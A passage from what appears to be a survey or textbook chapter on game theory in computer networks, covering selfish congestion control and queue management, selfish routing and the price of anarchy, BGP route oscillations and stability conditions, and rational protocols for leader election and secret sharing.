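As g approaches zero, the equilibrium window grows without limit. In *Oblivious AQM and Nash Equilibria*, Dutta, Goel and Heidemann examined this extreme case, in which senders care only about goodput, the rate at which their packets get through. They assumed that each sender's packets arrive at random times, at an average rate the sender controls.

Selfish senders provably have no equilibrium when the router uses a drop-tail queue. The same holds for RED (random early detection), which starts dropping packets at random before the queue is full. Both queues drop everyone's packets at the same rate, and that rate rises too little to cancel the benefit of sending more, so every sender gains by speeding up.

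Dutta and colleagues then asked whether a router could create an equilibrium while still treating all packets alike. Suppose n equal senders produce a total load λ, measured as a fraction of the link's capacity, and the router drops a fraction p of the packets. A sender that speeds up slightly gets 1 − p of its extra packets through. But it also raises the drop rate for the λ/n it was already sending. The gain and the loss balance when

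dp/dλ = n(1 − p)/λ.

Their first design, VLRED, meets this condition, but goodput falls towards zero as the number of senders grows. For the second, EN-AQM, they chose the total load they wanted at equilibrium, 1 − 1/(4n²), and solved for the drop rate that would produce it. A single sender then settles at three quarters of capacity and loses nothing. With ten senders, the router drops about 39 percent of packets and the link delivers about 61 percent of its capacity. As the number of senders grows, these figures approach 42 and 58 percent. Dutta and colleagues call this efficient because goodput never falls below a fixed floor, although the link delivers well below its capacity.

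EN-AQM has a more serious weakness, which is that its target load barely changes with the number of senders. The target is 0.9975 for ten senders and 0.9979 for eleven, and it changes by only about half a millionth between 100 and 101. Ordinary fluctuations in traffic would hide differences that small, so senders could hardly find the equilibrium by trial and error. Dutta and colleagues proved that every efficient scheme of this type has the same problem, because the difference in load between n and n + 1 senders shrinks faster than 1/n². They concluded that senders would need help from the router or a new protocol to reach the equilibrium.

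RED does have an equilibrium in the window game, where senders are penalized for losses, but Chung and Pyrga found it little better than drop-tail's. If g is 1 or slightly less, many senders together still send about twice the number of packets at which RED begins to drop them.

### Selfish versions of TCP

A sender could also keep TCP and change its settings. In *Selfish Behavior and Stability of the Internet* (2002), Akella, Seshan and colleagues used analysis and simulation to study a game in which each sender sets how quickly its window grows and how far it shrinks after a loss. The payoff is again goodput. They found that the result depends on how a sender recovers from losses.

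With Reno and drop-tail queues, the equilibria were reasonably efficient. When Reno loses several packets at once, it often has to wait for a timer to run out before it can resume. The losses an aggressive Reno sender causes therefore slow it down, as if g were large. SACK, a newer version in which the receiver reports exactly which packets have arrived, removes this penalty because a sender can replace several lost packets without stalling. With SACK, the equilibria were very inefficient under both drop-tail and RED.

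*Near rationality and competitive equilibria in networked systems* (Christin, Grossklags and Chuang, 2004) gives the goodput formula behind the SACK result. If sender i adds αᵢ packets to its window each round trip and the others add A in total, sender i gets a fraction αᵢ/(αᵢ + A) of the link. When ten senders each add one packet, each gets a tenth of the link, but a sender that adds nine instead gets half, and adding more always increases its share. A sender also does best by not slowing down at all after losses. At equilibrium, every sender has switched congestion control off. The Internet has not collapsed this way, possibly because most users would find it hard to alter their computers' software. Companies with their own software do choose among rival congestion control rules, such as BBR and CUBIC, which compete for the same queues.

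A sender can also gain while following TCP exactly. Shenker's *Making Greed Work in Networks* points out that opening several connections at once is also a form of cheating, because TCP divides a link among connections, not users. If ten users share a link and one opens ten connections while the others open one each, that user gets 10/19 of the capacity, or about 53 percent.

Akella and colleagues found that a simple change to the queue, based on a method called CHOKe, restored efficiency. When a packet arrives, the router compares it with one or more packets picked at random from the queue, and if two come from the same sender, it drops both. With a single comparison, the share of a sender's arriving packets dropped this way equals its share of the queue, so a sender that occupies half the queue loses half its arriving packets. The router does this without keeping records about any sender.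 Chung and Pyrga note that the finding assumes all senders use some form of TCP, and that the number of comparisons has to change with the number of greedy senders.

### Changing the queue

CHOKe belongs to a line of work that began with John Nagle. In 1985 Nagle considered a network whose routers had unlimited storage, served packets in order of arrival and discarded any that had waited too long. Under overload, the queue grows until every packet expires before its turn, so the network delivers nothing despite its unlimited storage. Nagle proposed giving each source its own queue at the router and serving the queues in rotation, so a source that sends too much lengthens only its own queue. Shenker credits Nagle with first describing how the order of service changes the senders' game.

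Fair queueing, which Demers, Keshav and Shenker developed in 1989, uses this principle. It gives each sender at least an equal share of the link if the sender has enough traffic to use it. In the earlier example, the deviator with a window of 44 would still get 10 packets through but lose the other 34. Its payoff would be −24 instead of 21.7, and the other nine senders would each keep their payoff of 10.

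A router can create the same incentive without separate queues. Gao, Jain and Schulman proposed a rule under which the router keeps track of the greediest sender and, when the queue overflows, drops only that sender's packets. If the overflow is larger than everything that sender sent, the router drops some of the others' packets too. Chung and Pyrga proved that in the window game the senders then settle at C/n packets each, the fair and efficient outcome. The argument has three cases:

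- If the senders leave room in the queue, any of them gains by filling it.
- If the queue overflows, the greediest sender can cut its window by the number of packets it is losing and still deliver just as many.
- If the total is exactly C but the windows differ, a sender below C/n can raise its window to C/n at the expense of the greediest.

Only equal windows satisfy all three conditions. The result holds for any positive g, even if g differs between senders. If a lost packet carries no penalty, a sender can exceed its share without harming itself, and the equilibrium is no longer unique.

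Shenker studied what such rules can achieve when senders also care about delay. In his model, each sender chooses a rate, and its congestion is the average number of its packets waiting at the router. Each sender has a private preference for how much congestion to accept for more throughput. The designer controls only the order in which the router serves packets.

If the router serves packets in order of arrival, one sender's traffic delays everyone. Shenker compared this with a rule called Fair Share, which gives the highest priority to all of the slowest sender's packets and to the same amount of traffic from each of the others. The next priority covers the rest of the second-slowest sender's traffic and an equal amount from each faster sender, and so on. For two senders, A and B, with A using 0.2 of the link, his formulas give:

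| B's rate | A's packets waiting, order of arrival | A's packets waiting, Fair Share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.6 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| 0.7 | 2.00 | 0.33 |

Under Fair Share, B's extra traffic delays only B. Shenker proved that this rule always has exactly one equilibrium, that senders reach it by reasonable trial and error, and that no sender at equilibrium would prefer another's combination of rate and congestion. In the broad class of rules he considered, where no sender benefits when another sends more, Fair Share is the only rule that guarantees even one of these properties.

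Serving packets in order of arrival does much worse. Its equilibria are never efficient, meaning that some other allocation would make at least one sender better off and none worse off. Senders may also fail to reach an equilibrium. In Shenker's example, identical senders all adjust their rates at the same time. With ten senders, a small departure from equilibrium grows about ninefold at each step, and traffic alternates between too much and too little.

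No rule in Shenker's class guarantees an efficient equilibrium for every combination of preferences. Even Fair Share's equilibrium is efficient only in special cases, such as when all senders have the same preferences. The theorem covers routers that never discard packets, but *A Packet Dropping Mechanism for Efficient Operation of M/M/1 Queues* (Gai, Liu and Krishnamachari, 2011) allows drops. For senders who trade throughput against delay in one specified way, the price of anarchy without drops grows at least in proportion to the number of senders. If the router drops packets at random with a probability that depends on the total traffic, the designer can bring the price of anarchy as close to 1 as desired. This rule treats all senders alike. The senders in this model dislike delay, unlike those in Dutta's model.

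Kelly and colleagues showed that even under fair queueing, greedy senders may send too much and accept steady losses when the available capacity varies unpredictably. Suppose a sender's fair share is 5 packets half the time and 15 the other half, and it has to choose its rate in advance. If it sends 5, it delivers 5. If it sends 15, it delivers 10 on average and loses 5, so sending 15 is better if g is below 1. Kelly and colleagues also found networks with several congested links in which fair queueing wastes more capacity than serving packets in order of arrival, if senders ignore losses.

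Another long-standing objection to fair queueing was its overhead. Chung and Pyrga wrote in 2009 that the separate buffers and record-keeping made it unusable in practice. Newer hardware has weakened that objection. *ProNet* (2023) reports a test of two systems that enforce shares inside programmable switches, on links of 30 billion bits per second. The systems were meant to divide capacity between two groups of traffic in a ratio of 2 to 1, and they achieved ratios of 1.99 and 2.11. *The Role of End-to-End Congestion Control* raises the question of whether senders can safely ignore fairness and pursue only their own throughput if routers enforce fair shares.

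### Choosing routes selfishly

Senders can also compete by choosing which links to use. In the standard example, two roads, or two network links, connect the same endpoints and carry one unit of traffic made up of many tiny users. The first road always takes one hour. The second takes x hours when a fraction x of the traffic uses it.

Nobody has a reason to take the first road, because the second never takes longer. At equilibrium everyone uses the second road and travels for an hour. If half the users took each road, those on the first would need an hour and those on the second half an hour, an average of 45 minutes. The price of anarchy is therefore 1/0.75, or 4/3. This ratio compares average delays, whereas Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou measured the load on the busiest link.

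Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved in 2002 that 4/3 is the worst possible ratio on any network, however large, if the delay on each link is a constant plus an amount proportional to its traffic. A short argument shows why. Let fₑ be the equilibrium traffic on link e, fₑ* the traffic in the best arrangement, and dₑ the delay as a function of traffic. At equilibrium everyone is on a quickest route. If the delays stayed frozen at their equilibrium values, moving users to the best arrangement could therefore not reduce the total delay:

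Σ fₑ dₑ(fₑ) ≤ Σ fₑ* dₑ(fₑ).

The right-hand side overstates the total delay of the best arrangement because it uses each link's delay at equilibrium. With delays of the form dₑ(x) = ax + b, the overstatement on a link is a·fₑ*(fₑ − fₑ*), which is at most a·fₑ²/4 and so at most a quarter of that link's total delay at equilibrium. The equilibrium total therefore exceeds the best total by at most a quarter of the equilibrium total, so it is at most 4/3 of the best total.

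A second network also reaches this limit, and adding a link to it makes everyone slower. Suppose there are two routes, each with one link that takes a full hour and one that takes x hours, where x is the fraction of traffic using it. Traffic splits evenly, and each trip takes 1.5 hours. If a shortcut with no delay then connects the two links whose delay depends on traffic, everyone takes both of those links, and each trip takes 2 hours. This is the Braess paradox, and *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (2025) uses it as the worst case for linear delays.

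The limit rises when delay grows more steeply with traffic. *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025) gives about 1.63 for quadratic delays and about 1.90 for cubic ones. If the second road in the first example takes x¹⁰⁰ hours, the ratio is about 18. The ratio has no upper limit for delays in general, including those of a simple queue, where waiting time rises sharply as a link approaches capacity. Roughgarden and Tardos also proved, in essence, that doubling the capacity of every link would make up for the loss.

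*On Selfish Routing in Internet-Like Environments* (Qiu, Yang and colleagues, 2004) tests whether the Internet resembles these worst cases by computing equilibria for realistic networks. These include the backbone of a large Internet provider with its actual traffic, the networks of nine other providers taken from published maps, and randomly generated networks. The study uses five formulas for delay and varies the traffic tenfold.

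When users chose their own routes, the average delay was usually almost the same as the best achievable and always within 30 percent of it. In some networks it was less than half the delay under conventional routing, which operators tune to avoid overloading links. Qiu and colleagues give two reasons for the good results. The worst cases occur only when a short, narrow link runs beside a long, wide one, which is uncommon in real networks. Providers also build in spare capacity for failures, so only a few links become congested.

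Those few links carried a heavy load. In the large provider's network, the busiest link was nearly full even when traffic was light enough for conventional routing to leave it mostly idle. Many operators keep their links well below half full so that they can reroute traffic when equipment fails, and selfish routing uses up that margin. The equilibrium therefore looks harmless only if the analysis counts users' delay and ignores the operator's need for spare capacity.

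Most users cannot choose a complete path through the Internet, but they can relay traffic through other cooperating computers. Qiu and colleagues found that relaying worked about as well for users as choosing the full path, unless the provider's own routes were poorly chosen. Relaying also interfered with the provider's attempts to manage congestion. When a provider shifts traffic away from a busy link, users choose new relays, so the provider's forecast of where the traffic will go is wrong.

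## Proof that a system may never settle: peer links and Internet routes

Senders who care only about goodput have no equilibrium at a drop-tail queue, because each always gains by sending more. A system can also lack a pure equilibrium when its participants choose from a short, fixed list of options. They then keep returning to choices they had abandoned, even if no computer fails and nobody joins or leaves.

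### Peers that choose their own links

In some file-sharing networks each computer, or peer, decides which other peers to connect to and sends its searches along those links. Moscibroda, Schmid and Wattenhofer (2006), in *On the Topologies Formed by Selfish Peers*, modelled this choice as a game. A peer pays α for each link it maintains. It also pays for detours, which the model measures by stretch: the length of the shortest route through the network's links, divided by the direct distance. A stretch of 1 means no detour. If peer i maintains |sᵢ| links, its cost is

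cᵢ = α|sᵢ| + Σⱼ stretch(i, j),

where the sum runs over all other peers. In a system with many urgent searches α is small, and in an archive of large files it is larger.

In an equilibrium no stretch exceeds α + 1, because a peer with a larger stretch could add a direct link at cost α and reduce that stretch to 1. With n peers, the total cost of an equilibrium is therefore at most on the order of αn². Any connected network costs at least about αn + n², since it needs at least n − 1 links and no stretch is below 1. Dividing the first bound by the second shows that the price of anarchy grows no faster than the smaller of α and n.

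Some networks are that inefficient. Moscibroda and colleagues placed peers along a line, with each gap much longer than the one before. In one equilibrium, every peer links to its nearest neighbour on the left, and every second peer also links to the peer two places to its right. Searches for the peers in between have to overshoot and come back, which makes the trip almost α times as long as a direct one. Adding the missing link would raise a peer's cost by α and save it less than that. Linking every peer to both its neighbours would remove the detours. With 101 peers, the equilibrium's total cost is about 2.6 times that of this arrangement when α is 10, and about 9 times when α is 100.

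### Five clusters without an equilibrium

Other layouts have no pure equilibrium at all. The example that Moscibroda and colleagues constructed has two lower clusters of peers, 1 and 2, and three upper clusters, A, B and C. Each cluster contains k peers very close together, and α is 0.6k. Dividing all costs by k makes the arithmetic easier: a link costs 0.6, and each cluster counts as a single destination. The distances are roughly these, with one adjustable constant in the construction set to 0.01:

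| | To A | To B | To C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **From cluster 1** | 1.96 | 2 | 2.45 |
| **From cluster 2** | 2.45 | 2 | 2.01 |

Clusters 1 and 2 are 0.98 apart, A and B are 1.14 apart, and B and C are 1 apart. In any equilibrium, each of these pairs would have links in both directions. Cluster 1 would also have a link to A, and cluster 2 would have exactly one link to the upper clusters, to either B or C. That leaves few arrangements to check, and four of them form a cycle. The costs below are for the peer that makes the change and include its stretches to B and C and any link it maintains to either.

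| Cluster 1 links to | Cluster 2 links to | Profitable change | Cost before | Cost after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | A peer in cluster 1 adds a link to B | 3.11 | 2.82 |
| A and B | B | A peer in cluster 2 replaces its link to B with one to C | 3.093 | 3.090 |
| A and B | C | A peer in cluster 1 drops its link to B | 2.82 | 2.77 |
| A | C | A peer in cluster 2 replaces its link to C with one to B | 3.105 | 3.093 |

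The last change restores the arrangement in the first row. Cluster 1 adds the link to B because it shortens the trips to both B and C. Once cluster 2 links to C, cluster 1 can reach C just as easily through cluster 2. Its own link to B then shortens only the trip to B, which reduces the stretch by 0.55, less than the link's cost of 0.6.

While cluster 1 links to B, cluster 2 can reach B through cluster 1 over a distance of 2.98, so it does slightly better by linking to C. When cluster 1 drops its link to B, cluster 2's shortest detour to B grows to 3.01, and it does better by linking to B directly.

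In the two remaining arrangements, cluster 1 links to A and C. *Dynamics and Cooperation* (Schmid, 2008), a doctoral thesis that repeats the analysis, also compares the costs in these cases, and in both some peer gains by changing its links. The instance therefore has no pure equilibrium. Similar instances exist however large α is, because the clusters can grow with it. But cluster 2 gains less than half a percent each time it changes, so even a small cost of switching links would stop this cycle.

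Moscibroda and colleagues also proved that deciding whether a given network has a pure equilibrium is NP-hard, so a fast general method would also solve a large class of famous problems for which nobody knows one. Their proof translates a logical formula into a network, with a copy of the five-cluster pattern for each condition in the formula. If some variable satisfies a condition, that variable provides a detour of length 3.2, which is short enough that the peers have no reason to keep changing links. Otherwise the detour has length 4.2 and the cycle continues. Laoutaris, Poplawski and colleagues (2008), in *Bounded Budget Connection (BBC) Games*, proved the same kind of hardness for participants who buy links from a fixed budget.

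These results concern worst cases, and simulated networks often settle. In *Characterizing Selfishly Constructed Overlay Routing Networks*, Chun, Fonseca and colleagues started from random networks and let each computer in turn choose the best set of links for itself, counting total distance instead of stretch. They then studied the resulting equilibria. For larger networks they used a simpler search that changes one link at a time and may stop before reaching an equilibrium. Without a limit on links, a few computers maintained many links and most of the others connected to those few. Capping the number of links per computer made the network more resistant to attack.

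### How networks choose Internet routes

The Internet consists of separately run networks, such as those of service providers, companies and universities, which find routes to one another with the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP). For each destination, a network tells its neighbours the full path it uses, and each neighbour may adopt that path by adding itself to the front. To avoid loops, a network rejects any path that already includes it.

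BGP chooses among available paths first by the operator's own preference, then by shortest length, and then by a tie-break. An operator may prefer a long path through a paying customer to a short one through a supplier that charges for traffic. Protocols that always choose the shortest path are certain to settle, but a protocol that lets each network rank paths its own way may not.

Griffin, Shepherd and Wilfong (2002), in *The Stable Paths Problem and Interdomain Routing*, simplified BGP to the stable paths problem, which has a set of linked networks and one destination, numbered 0. Each network has a ranked list of permitted paths to the destination. An assignment gives each network one path or none, and is stable if every network has the best permitted path that it can form by extending a neighbour's current path. If a network's payoff is the rank of its path, a stable assignment is a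 pure Nash equilibrium.

### Three networks that never agree

*An Analysis of BGP Convergence Properties*, by Griffin and Wilfong, gives an example with no stable assignment, called BAD GADGET. Networks 1, 2 and 3 form a ring around the destination, and each has a direct link to it. Network 1 prefers to go through network 3, network 2 through network 1, and network 3 through network 2, as long as that neighbour uses its direct link. Otherwise, each prefers its own direct link.

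Suppose the networks update one at a time, and network 1 has just switched to the route through network 3.

| Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Next change |
|---|---|---|---|
| via 3 | direct | direct | Network 3 switches to the route via 2 |
| via 3 | direct | via 2 | Network 1 loses its preferred route and goes direct |
| direct | direct | via 2 | Network 2 switches to the route via 1 |
| direct | via 1 | via 2 | Network 3 loses its preferred route and goes direct |
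| direct | via 1 | direct | Network 1 switches to the route via 3 |
| via 3 | via 1 | direct | Network 2 loses its preferred route and goes direct |

After the sixth change the networks are back in the first row. No other timing would let them settle, because no stable state exists. In a stable state, each network would go through its neighbour exactly when that neighbour went direct. Direct and indirect routes would then have to alternate around the ring, which is impossible with three networks.

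Traffic can still get through while routes keep changing. In every row of the table, at least one network uses its direct link, so all packets reach the destination. If all three networks switch to their neighbours at the same moment, packets travel in a circle until the networks switch back. *Routing regardless of Network Stability* (Laekhanukit, Vetta and Wilfong, 2013) notes that most theoretical work is about whether routes settle and leaves out what happens to the packets.

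A network can also become unstable after working well for years. In another example from Griffin and Wilfong, networks 1, 2 and 3 all reach a popular website through a fast fourth network. Each has a backup plan to go through one of the others if its own link to the fourth network fails. Each plan is sensible on its own, though one is out of date because its busy administrators have not revised it. But if the fourth network loses its link to the website, the three backup plans together form a BAD GADGET.

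### Stable states that networks fail to reach

A system may also oscillate even though it has a stable state. Suppose two networks each have a direct link to the destination, but each prefers to go through the other. This system has two stable states. In each, one network uses its direct link and the other goes through it. If the networks update one at a time, they reach one of these states. If they always update together, they switch back and forth forever, as Jaggard and colleagues' theorem on games with two or more pure equilibria predicts. Griffin and Wilfong considered such exact timing unlikely to last in practice.

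A system can also have a stable state and become unable to reach it. Griffin and Wilfong connected this pair to a BAD GADGET that becomes active only if network 1 goes direct. The combined system has one stable state, in which network 2 goes direct and network 1 goes through network 2. But if network 1 updates first, it goes direct, network 2 then goes through network 1, and neither has any reason to change again. The BAD GADGET then oscillates forever, whatever the timing.

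A third example, NAUGHTY GADGET, has a single stable state. The networks can always reach it, but they may oscillate for any length of time first. Griffin, Shepherd and Wilfong mapped the example's 81 possible states in *Policy Disputes in Path-Vector Protocols* and found a group that the networks can cycle through indefinitely.

An operator who sees routes changing cannot easily tell these situations apart, and a faulty router produces similar symptoms. BGP operators can use damping, which makes routers temporarily ignore a route that changes too often, but Griffin and Wilfong point out that this only slows an oscillation.

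### Oscillations in running networks

Griffin and Wilfong knew of no real instability caused by BGP's failure to settle. By 2002, engineers had documented persistent oscillations, but these arose inside individual networks. In *Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) Persistent Route Oscillation Condition* (2002), McPherson, Gill and colleagues traced them to an interaction between two features.

In a large network, it would be impractical for every router to exchange routes with every other, so many operators have a few central routers collect routes and pass on only the one each ranks best. The second feature is a number that a neighbouring network attaches to its routes to show which entry point it prefers, with lower numbers preferred. Routers compare these numbers only between routes from the same neighbour, then choose among the remaining routes by internal distance.

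In one of the documented cases, two central routers, P and Q, choose among three routes to the same destination:

| Route | Neighbour | Neighbour's number | Distance from P | Distance from Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | first | 10 | 5 | 6 |
| Y | second | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Z | second | 0 | 13 | 12 |

P always has X and Y available, and Q always has Z. Each learns of the other's routes only when the other selects one.

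1. P chooses Y, which is nearer than X, and announces it to Q.
2. Q compares Y with Z. Both come from the same neighbour, so Q chooses Z for its lower number and announces it.
3. Z's lower number now rules out Y at P as well. P chooses X, which is nearer than Z, and announces it.
4. Q also finds X nearer than Z, so it switches to X and withdraws Z.
5. With Z gone, P can consider Y again, and the cycle restarts.

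The rules rank Y above X, X above Z, and Z above Y, a cycle of the same form as the one in BAD GADGET. If both routers could see all three routes, both would choose X and stay with it. Since one company owns both routers, the problem comes from the protocol's rules, not from a conflict between selfish participants.

McPherson and colleagues recommended designing the network so that distances between groups of routers exceed distances within them. Q would then keep Z, and P would settle on X. Networks with several layers of central routers can oscillate in a more complicated way, which operators can prevent by using only one layer or, where feasible, ignoring the neighbours' numbers. Operators could also set preferences for individual destinations, but McPherson and colleagues knew of no large provider that did so. A later change to BGP, described in Chen and Sangli's *RFC 5004*, avoids unnecessary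 switches between routes, which stops some oscillations but not all.

### Conditions that restore stability

Griffin, Shepherd and Wilfong identified the circular pattern behind these failures and named it a dispute wheel. A dispute wheel is a ring of networks, each with its own path to the destination. Each network also has a path that leads to the next network in the ring and then follows that network's own path, and it ranks this path at least as high as its own. BAD GADGET is a dispute wheel in which each network's own path is its direct link to the destination.

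If a system has no dispute wheel, it has exactly one stable assignment, and the networks reach it whatever the order of their messages. Both properties still hold if any set of links fails. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since some systems with a dispute wheel also settle.

Choosing paths by total cost rules out dispute wheels if every link has a positive cost. Let Qᵢ be the own path of network i in the ring, and Rᵢ its path to the next network. A wheel would require

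cost(Rᵢ) + cost(Qᵢ₊₁) ≤ cost(Qᵢ)

for every i. Adding these inequalities around the ring cancels all the Q terms and leaves a total cost of at most zero for the paths Rᵢ, which is impossible. But choosing this way means giving up the freedom to prefer a longer path for business reasons.

Checking whether a real network can settle is harder, because operators often keep their preferences private and the general problem of deciding whether a stable assignment exists is NP-complete. Levin, Schapira and Zohar proved in *Interdomain Routing and Games* that the communication needed to decide it can also grow exponentially with the number of networks. The 2010 paper *On the Stable Paths Problem* defines a fractional version that always has a solution, but in ordinary BGP each network must choose a single path.

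Lixin Gao and Jennifer Rexford found conditions that networks can follow without revealing their preferences. They distinguish customers, who pay a provider to carry their traffic, from peers, who exchange traffic with each other, typically without payment. (These peers are whole networks, not file-sharing computers.) Lecture slides from Princeton University list three conditions:

- A network does not pass on routes learned from one peer or provider to another peer or provider.
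- No network is indirectly its own provider, so a customer's customer cannot also be one's provider.
- Every network prefers routes through customers to routes through peers and providers.

BAD GADGET cannot occur under these rules. Suppose some network in the ring prefers to go through a peer or provider. By the third rule, the destination is not its customer, so by the first rule it may offer its direct route only to its customers. The next network in the ring relies on that offer, so it must be a customer. It therefore prefers to go through a provider, and the same reasoning applies to each network around the ring. Each network would then be the provider of the next, which the second rule forbids. If instead every network prefers to go through a customer, the customer links also form a forbidden circle.

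The first and third rules mostly match networks' financial interests, since carrying traffic between two providers costs money and earns none. But operators sometimes have good reasons to break them. For example, one might prefer a peer's route because the link to a customer is congested. Griffin and colleagues note that a company may own several networks, and rules that make sense between competing firms may not make sense between its own divisions.

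Networks also break the first rule by mistake, which engineers call a route leak. In 2014, a participant on a network operators' mailing list suggested that better filtering of customers' routes would prevent such leaks. Tinka (2014), in *bgp convergence problem*, replied that in practice the engineers had to chase leaks several networks away every week. A leak does not by itself start an oscillation, but it violates the assumption the guarantee depends on.

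The guarantee also doesn't ensure that routes settle quickly. *There's something about MRAI*, a study of how quickly BGP settles, divides time into phases in which every network updates at least once. Without dispute wheels, the number of phases grows at most linearly with the number of networks, but the number of route changes within them can grow exponentially.

### When following BGP is an equilibrium

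A stable assignment is an equilibrium in the choice of routes if networks announce their paths truthfully, but a network may gain by lying about its paths. Suppose that network 3 has no direct link to the destination and depends on network 1. Network 1 has a direct link but prefers to go through network 2, as long as network 2 uses its own direct link. Network 2 would prefer to go through network 3, its paying customer, if network 3 had a direct link.

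If every network follows BGP, network 2 sends its traffic directly to network 0, network 1 goes through network 2, and network 3 has to use the long path 3–1–2–0. If network 3 falsely tells network 2 that it has a direct link to network 0, network 2 switches to the path through network 3. Network 1 then sends its traffic directly to network 0, and network 3 gets the shorter path 3–1–0. The lie can benefit network 3 even if the networks' real relationships satisfy all the Gao–Rexford conditions.

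Levin, Schapira and Zohar proved that following BGP is an ex post equilibrium if there is no dispute wheel and each network can verify that the paths its neighbours announce are available to them. In the example, network 2 would discover that network 3 has no direct link. Under these conditions, groups of networks also cannot gain by deviating together, and the result holds without payments. Standard BGP does not include this verification, so it does not meet all of the theorem's conditions even when its routes are stable.

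The theorem also assumes that a network cares only about the path its own traffic takes. In the example, network 3 has to carry network 2's traffic because network 3 lied, but this does not affect network 3's payoff in the model. A real network may earn money by carrying customers' traffic, which may give it a reason to attract that traffic that the theorem does not cover.

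## Theorems on protocols built to be equilibria

Following BGP is an equilibrium only under certain conditions, which its designers did not set out to meet. Other designers start from what participants want and look for rules that nobody gains by breaking. Much of this work concerns three standard tasks: choosing a leader, reconstructing a shared secret and agreeing on a value. In each, a protocol that works when every computer follows it can fail when participants are selfish, and how to fix it depends on what is assumed about their preferences.

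### Choosing a leader

Many systems need one computer to coordinate the rest. In a simple protocol for choosing this coordinator, each participant announces its identifying number and the highest number wins. If nobody cares who leads, following this rule is an equilibrium. But Abraham, Dolev and Halpern (2018), in *Distributed Protocols for Leader Election*, point out that a participant may want the job, for example because leading lowers its communication costs. If identifiers run from 1 to 1,000, every participant who wants to lead will announce 1,000, and the group can't tell which of them won.

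Their alternative, for a network where everyone can message everyone else directly, has three rounds:

1. Each participant sends its identifier to all the others.
2. Each participant sends everyone the list of identifiers it now has. If the lists differ, participants stop and there is no leader. Otherwise each draws a random number from 0 to n − 1, where n is the number of participants.
3. All participants send their random numbers at the same time. Each adds up the numbers, divides the sum by n and takes the remainder. A remainder of 0 selects the participant with the highest identifier, 1 selects the second highest, and so on.

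Suppose A, B and C have the identifiers 30, 20 and 10. If they draw 2, 0 and 2, the sum is 4 and the remainder is 1, so B leads. Now suppose C picks its number deliberately to become leader. The table shows who leads.

| Remainder of A's and B's numbers | C sends 0 | C sends 1 | C sends 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | B | C |
| 1 | B | C | A |
| 2 | C | A | B |

The three rows are equally likely because A and B draw at random, so C wins a third of the time whatever it sends. This holds even if B conspires with C, since A's number alone makes the rows equally likely. C could also send 0 to A and 1 to B, but A and B would then name different leaders, which counts as electing no leader. Abraham and colleagues proved that no coalition gains by deviating, even one of all but one participant.

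The proof assumes that no participant prefers having no leader to having a rival as leader. Yifrach and Mansour (2018) explain in *Fair Leader Election for Rational Agents in Asynchronous Rings and Networks* that a participant who preferred no leader to a particular winner would abort whenever that winner was about to be chosen. The proof also assumes that participants care only about who leads, and not about the effort of sending messages.

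Stopping the election also hurts the participant who stops it. Abraham and colleagues argue that the threat is still credible, because a participant who detects cheating can reasonably believe that someone else has already abandoned the election, in which case stopping does no further harm. With this belief, and if all outcomes without a leader are equally bad, the protocol is a sequential equilibrium, meaning that carrying out the threats is also a best response.

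### When messages can arrive at any time

The protocol fails if C can wait for the other two numbers, because C then knows which row of the table applies and picks the column in which it wins. In an asynchronous network, where a message may take any length of time, A and B cannot tell whether C is waiting or its message is slow.

Expected payoffs are also hard to define in such a network, because nobody knows how likely each order of message delivery is. Abraham and colleagues therefore require an ex post equilibrium, in which even a participant who knew the order in advance would not gain by deviating.

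Their solution uses Adi Shamir's method for splitting a secret. To split the number 7 among three people, a dealer can draw a line that has height 7 at position 0 and rises by 3 with each step. The three people receive its heights at positions 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 13 and 16. Any two of these shares determine the line and therefore the 7, while a single share is compatible with any secret. To require more than two shares, the dealer uses a more complicated curve.

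In the asynchronous protocol, each participant splits its random number in this way and sends one share to each of the others. Participants release the information that reveals the total only after everyone has confirmed that all the shares have arrived. C therefore must choose its number before it can learn the others'. In a fully connected network, the protocol is an ex post equilibrium against coalitions of k participants if n > 2k.

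No protocol can do better against participants with unlimited computing power. With two participants, some random choice eventually determines the leader, and the participant making that choice can claim whatever result it prefers. For larger groups, Abraham and colleagues split the participants in half and treat each half as one player.

Cryptography can get around this limit. Each participant first sends its number in a scrambled form that the others cannot read and the sender cannot change, then reveals it once all the scrambled numbers have arrived. If participants lack the computing power to break the scrambling, any coalition smaller than the whole group gains at most a negligible amount.

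Other results concern rings, where each participant can pass messages only to its neighbours. If messages arrive on schedule, a version of the protocol resists every coalition smaller than the whole ring. Two participants could cut the ring and stop the election, but they prefer having a leader.

However, everyone must know the size of the ring, because otherwise a participant could invent neighbours and claim their chances of winning too. In a ring of ten, a participant who invented ten others would win 11 times in 20 instead of once in ten.

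Asynchronous rings are harder. In a preliminary version of the paper in 2013, Abraham and colleagues claimed a protocol that resisted any coalition smaller than half the ring. Yifrach and Mansour showed that about 2∛n well-placed participants, or 20 in a ring of 1,000, could control the result. Because the attackers do not draw numbers of their own, fewer messages have to circulate, and the attackers learn the others' numbers in time to influence the total. Yifrach and Mansour's improved protocol keeps participants more closely synchronized and resists coalitions of up to about √n. Abraham and colleagues accepted the correction and left open whether a better protocol exists.

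### Reconstructing a shared secret

Participants in an election release their shares because they all want a result. Shamir's method is instead meant to divide a secret, such as a key, among n people so that any m of them can reconstruct it. In *Rational Secret Sharing and Multiparty Computation*, Halpern and Teague (2004) asked whether selfish people would hand over their shares. They assumed that each person wants above all to learn the secret and, after that, for as few others as possible to learn it.

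Suppose A, B and C each hold a share, all three shares are necessary, and everyone announces at the same time. If B and C both announce, A learns the secret either way, but if she withholds her share, only she learns it. If B or C withholds, A's share makes no difference. Withholding is therefore never worse for A and sometimes better. *Realistic versus Rational Secret Sharing* (2019) compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, the same kind of game as the relay example.

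If any three of five shares are enough to recover the secret, it is a Nash equilibrium for all five people to announce theirs, because one missing share changes nothing. Halpern and Teague consider this equilibrium unreasonable because a person loses nothing by withholding a share and would gain if exactly two others announced. They therefore repeatedly delete every strategy for which another always does at least as well and sometimes better, and require that the recommended behaviour survive.

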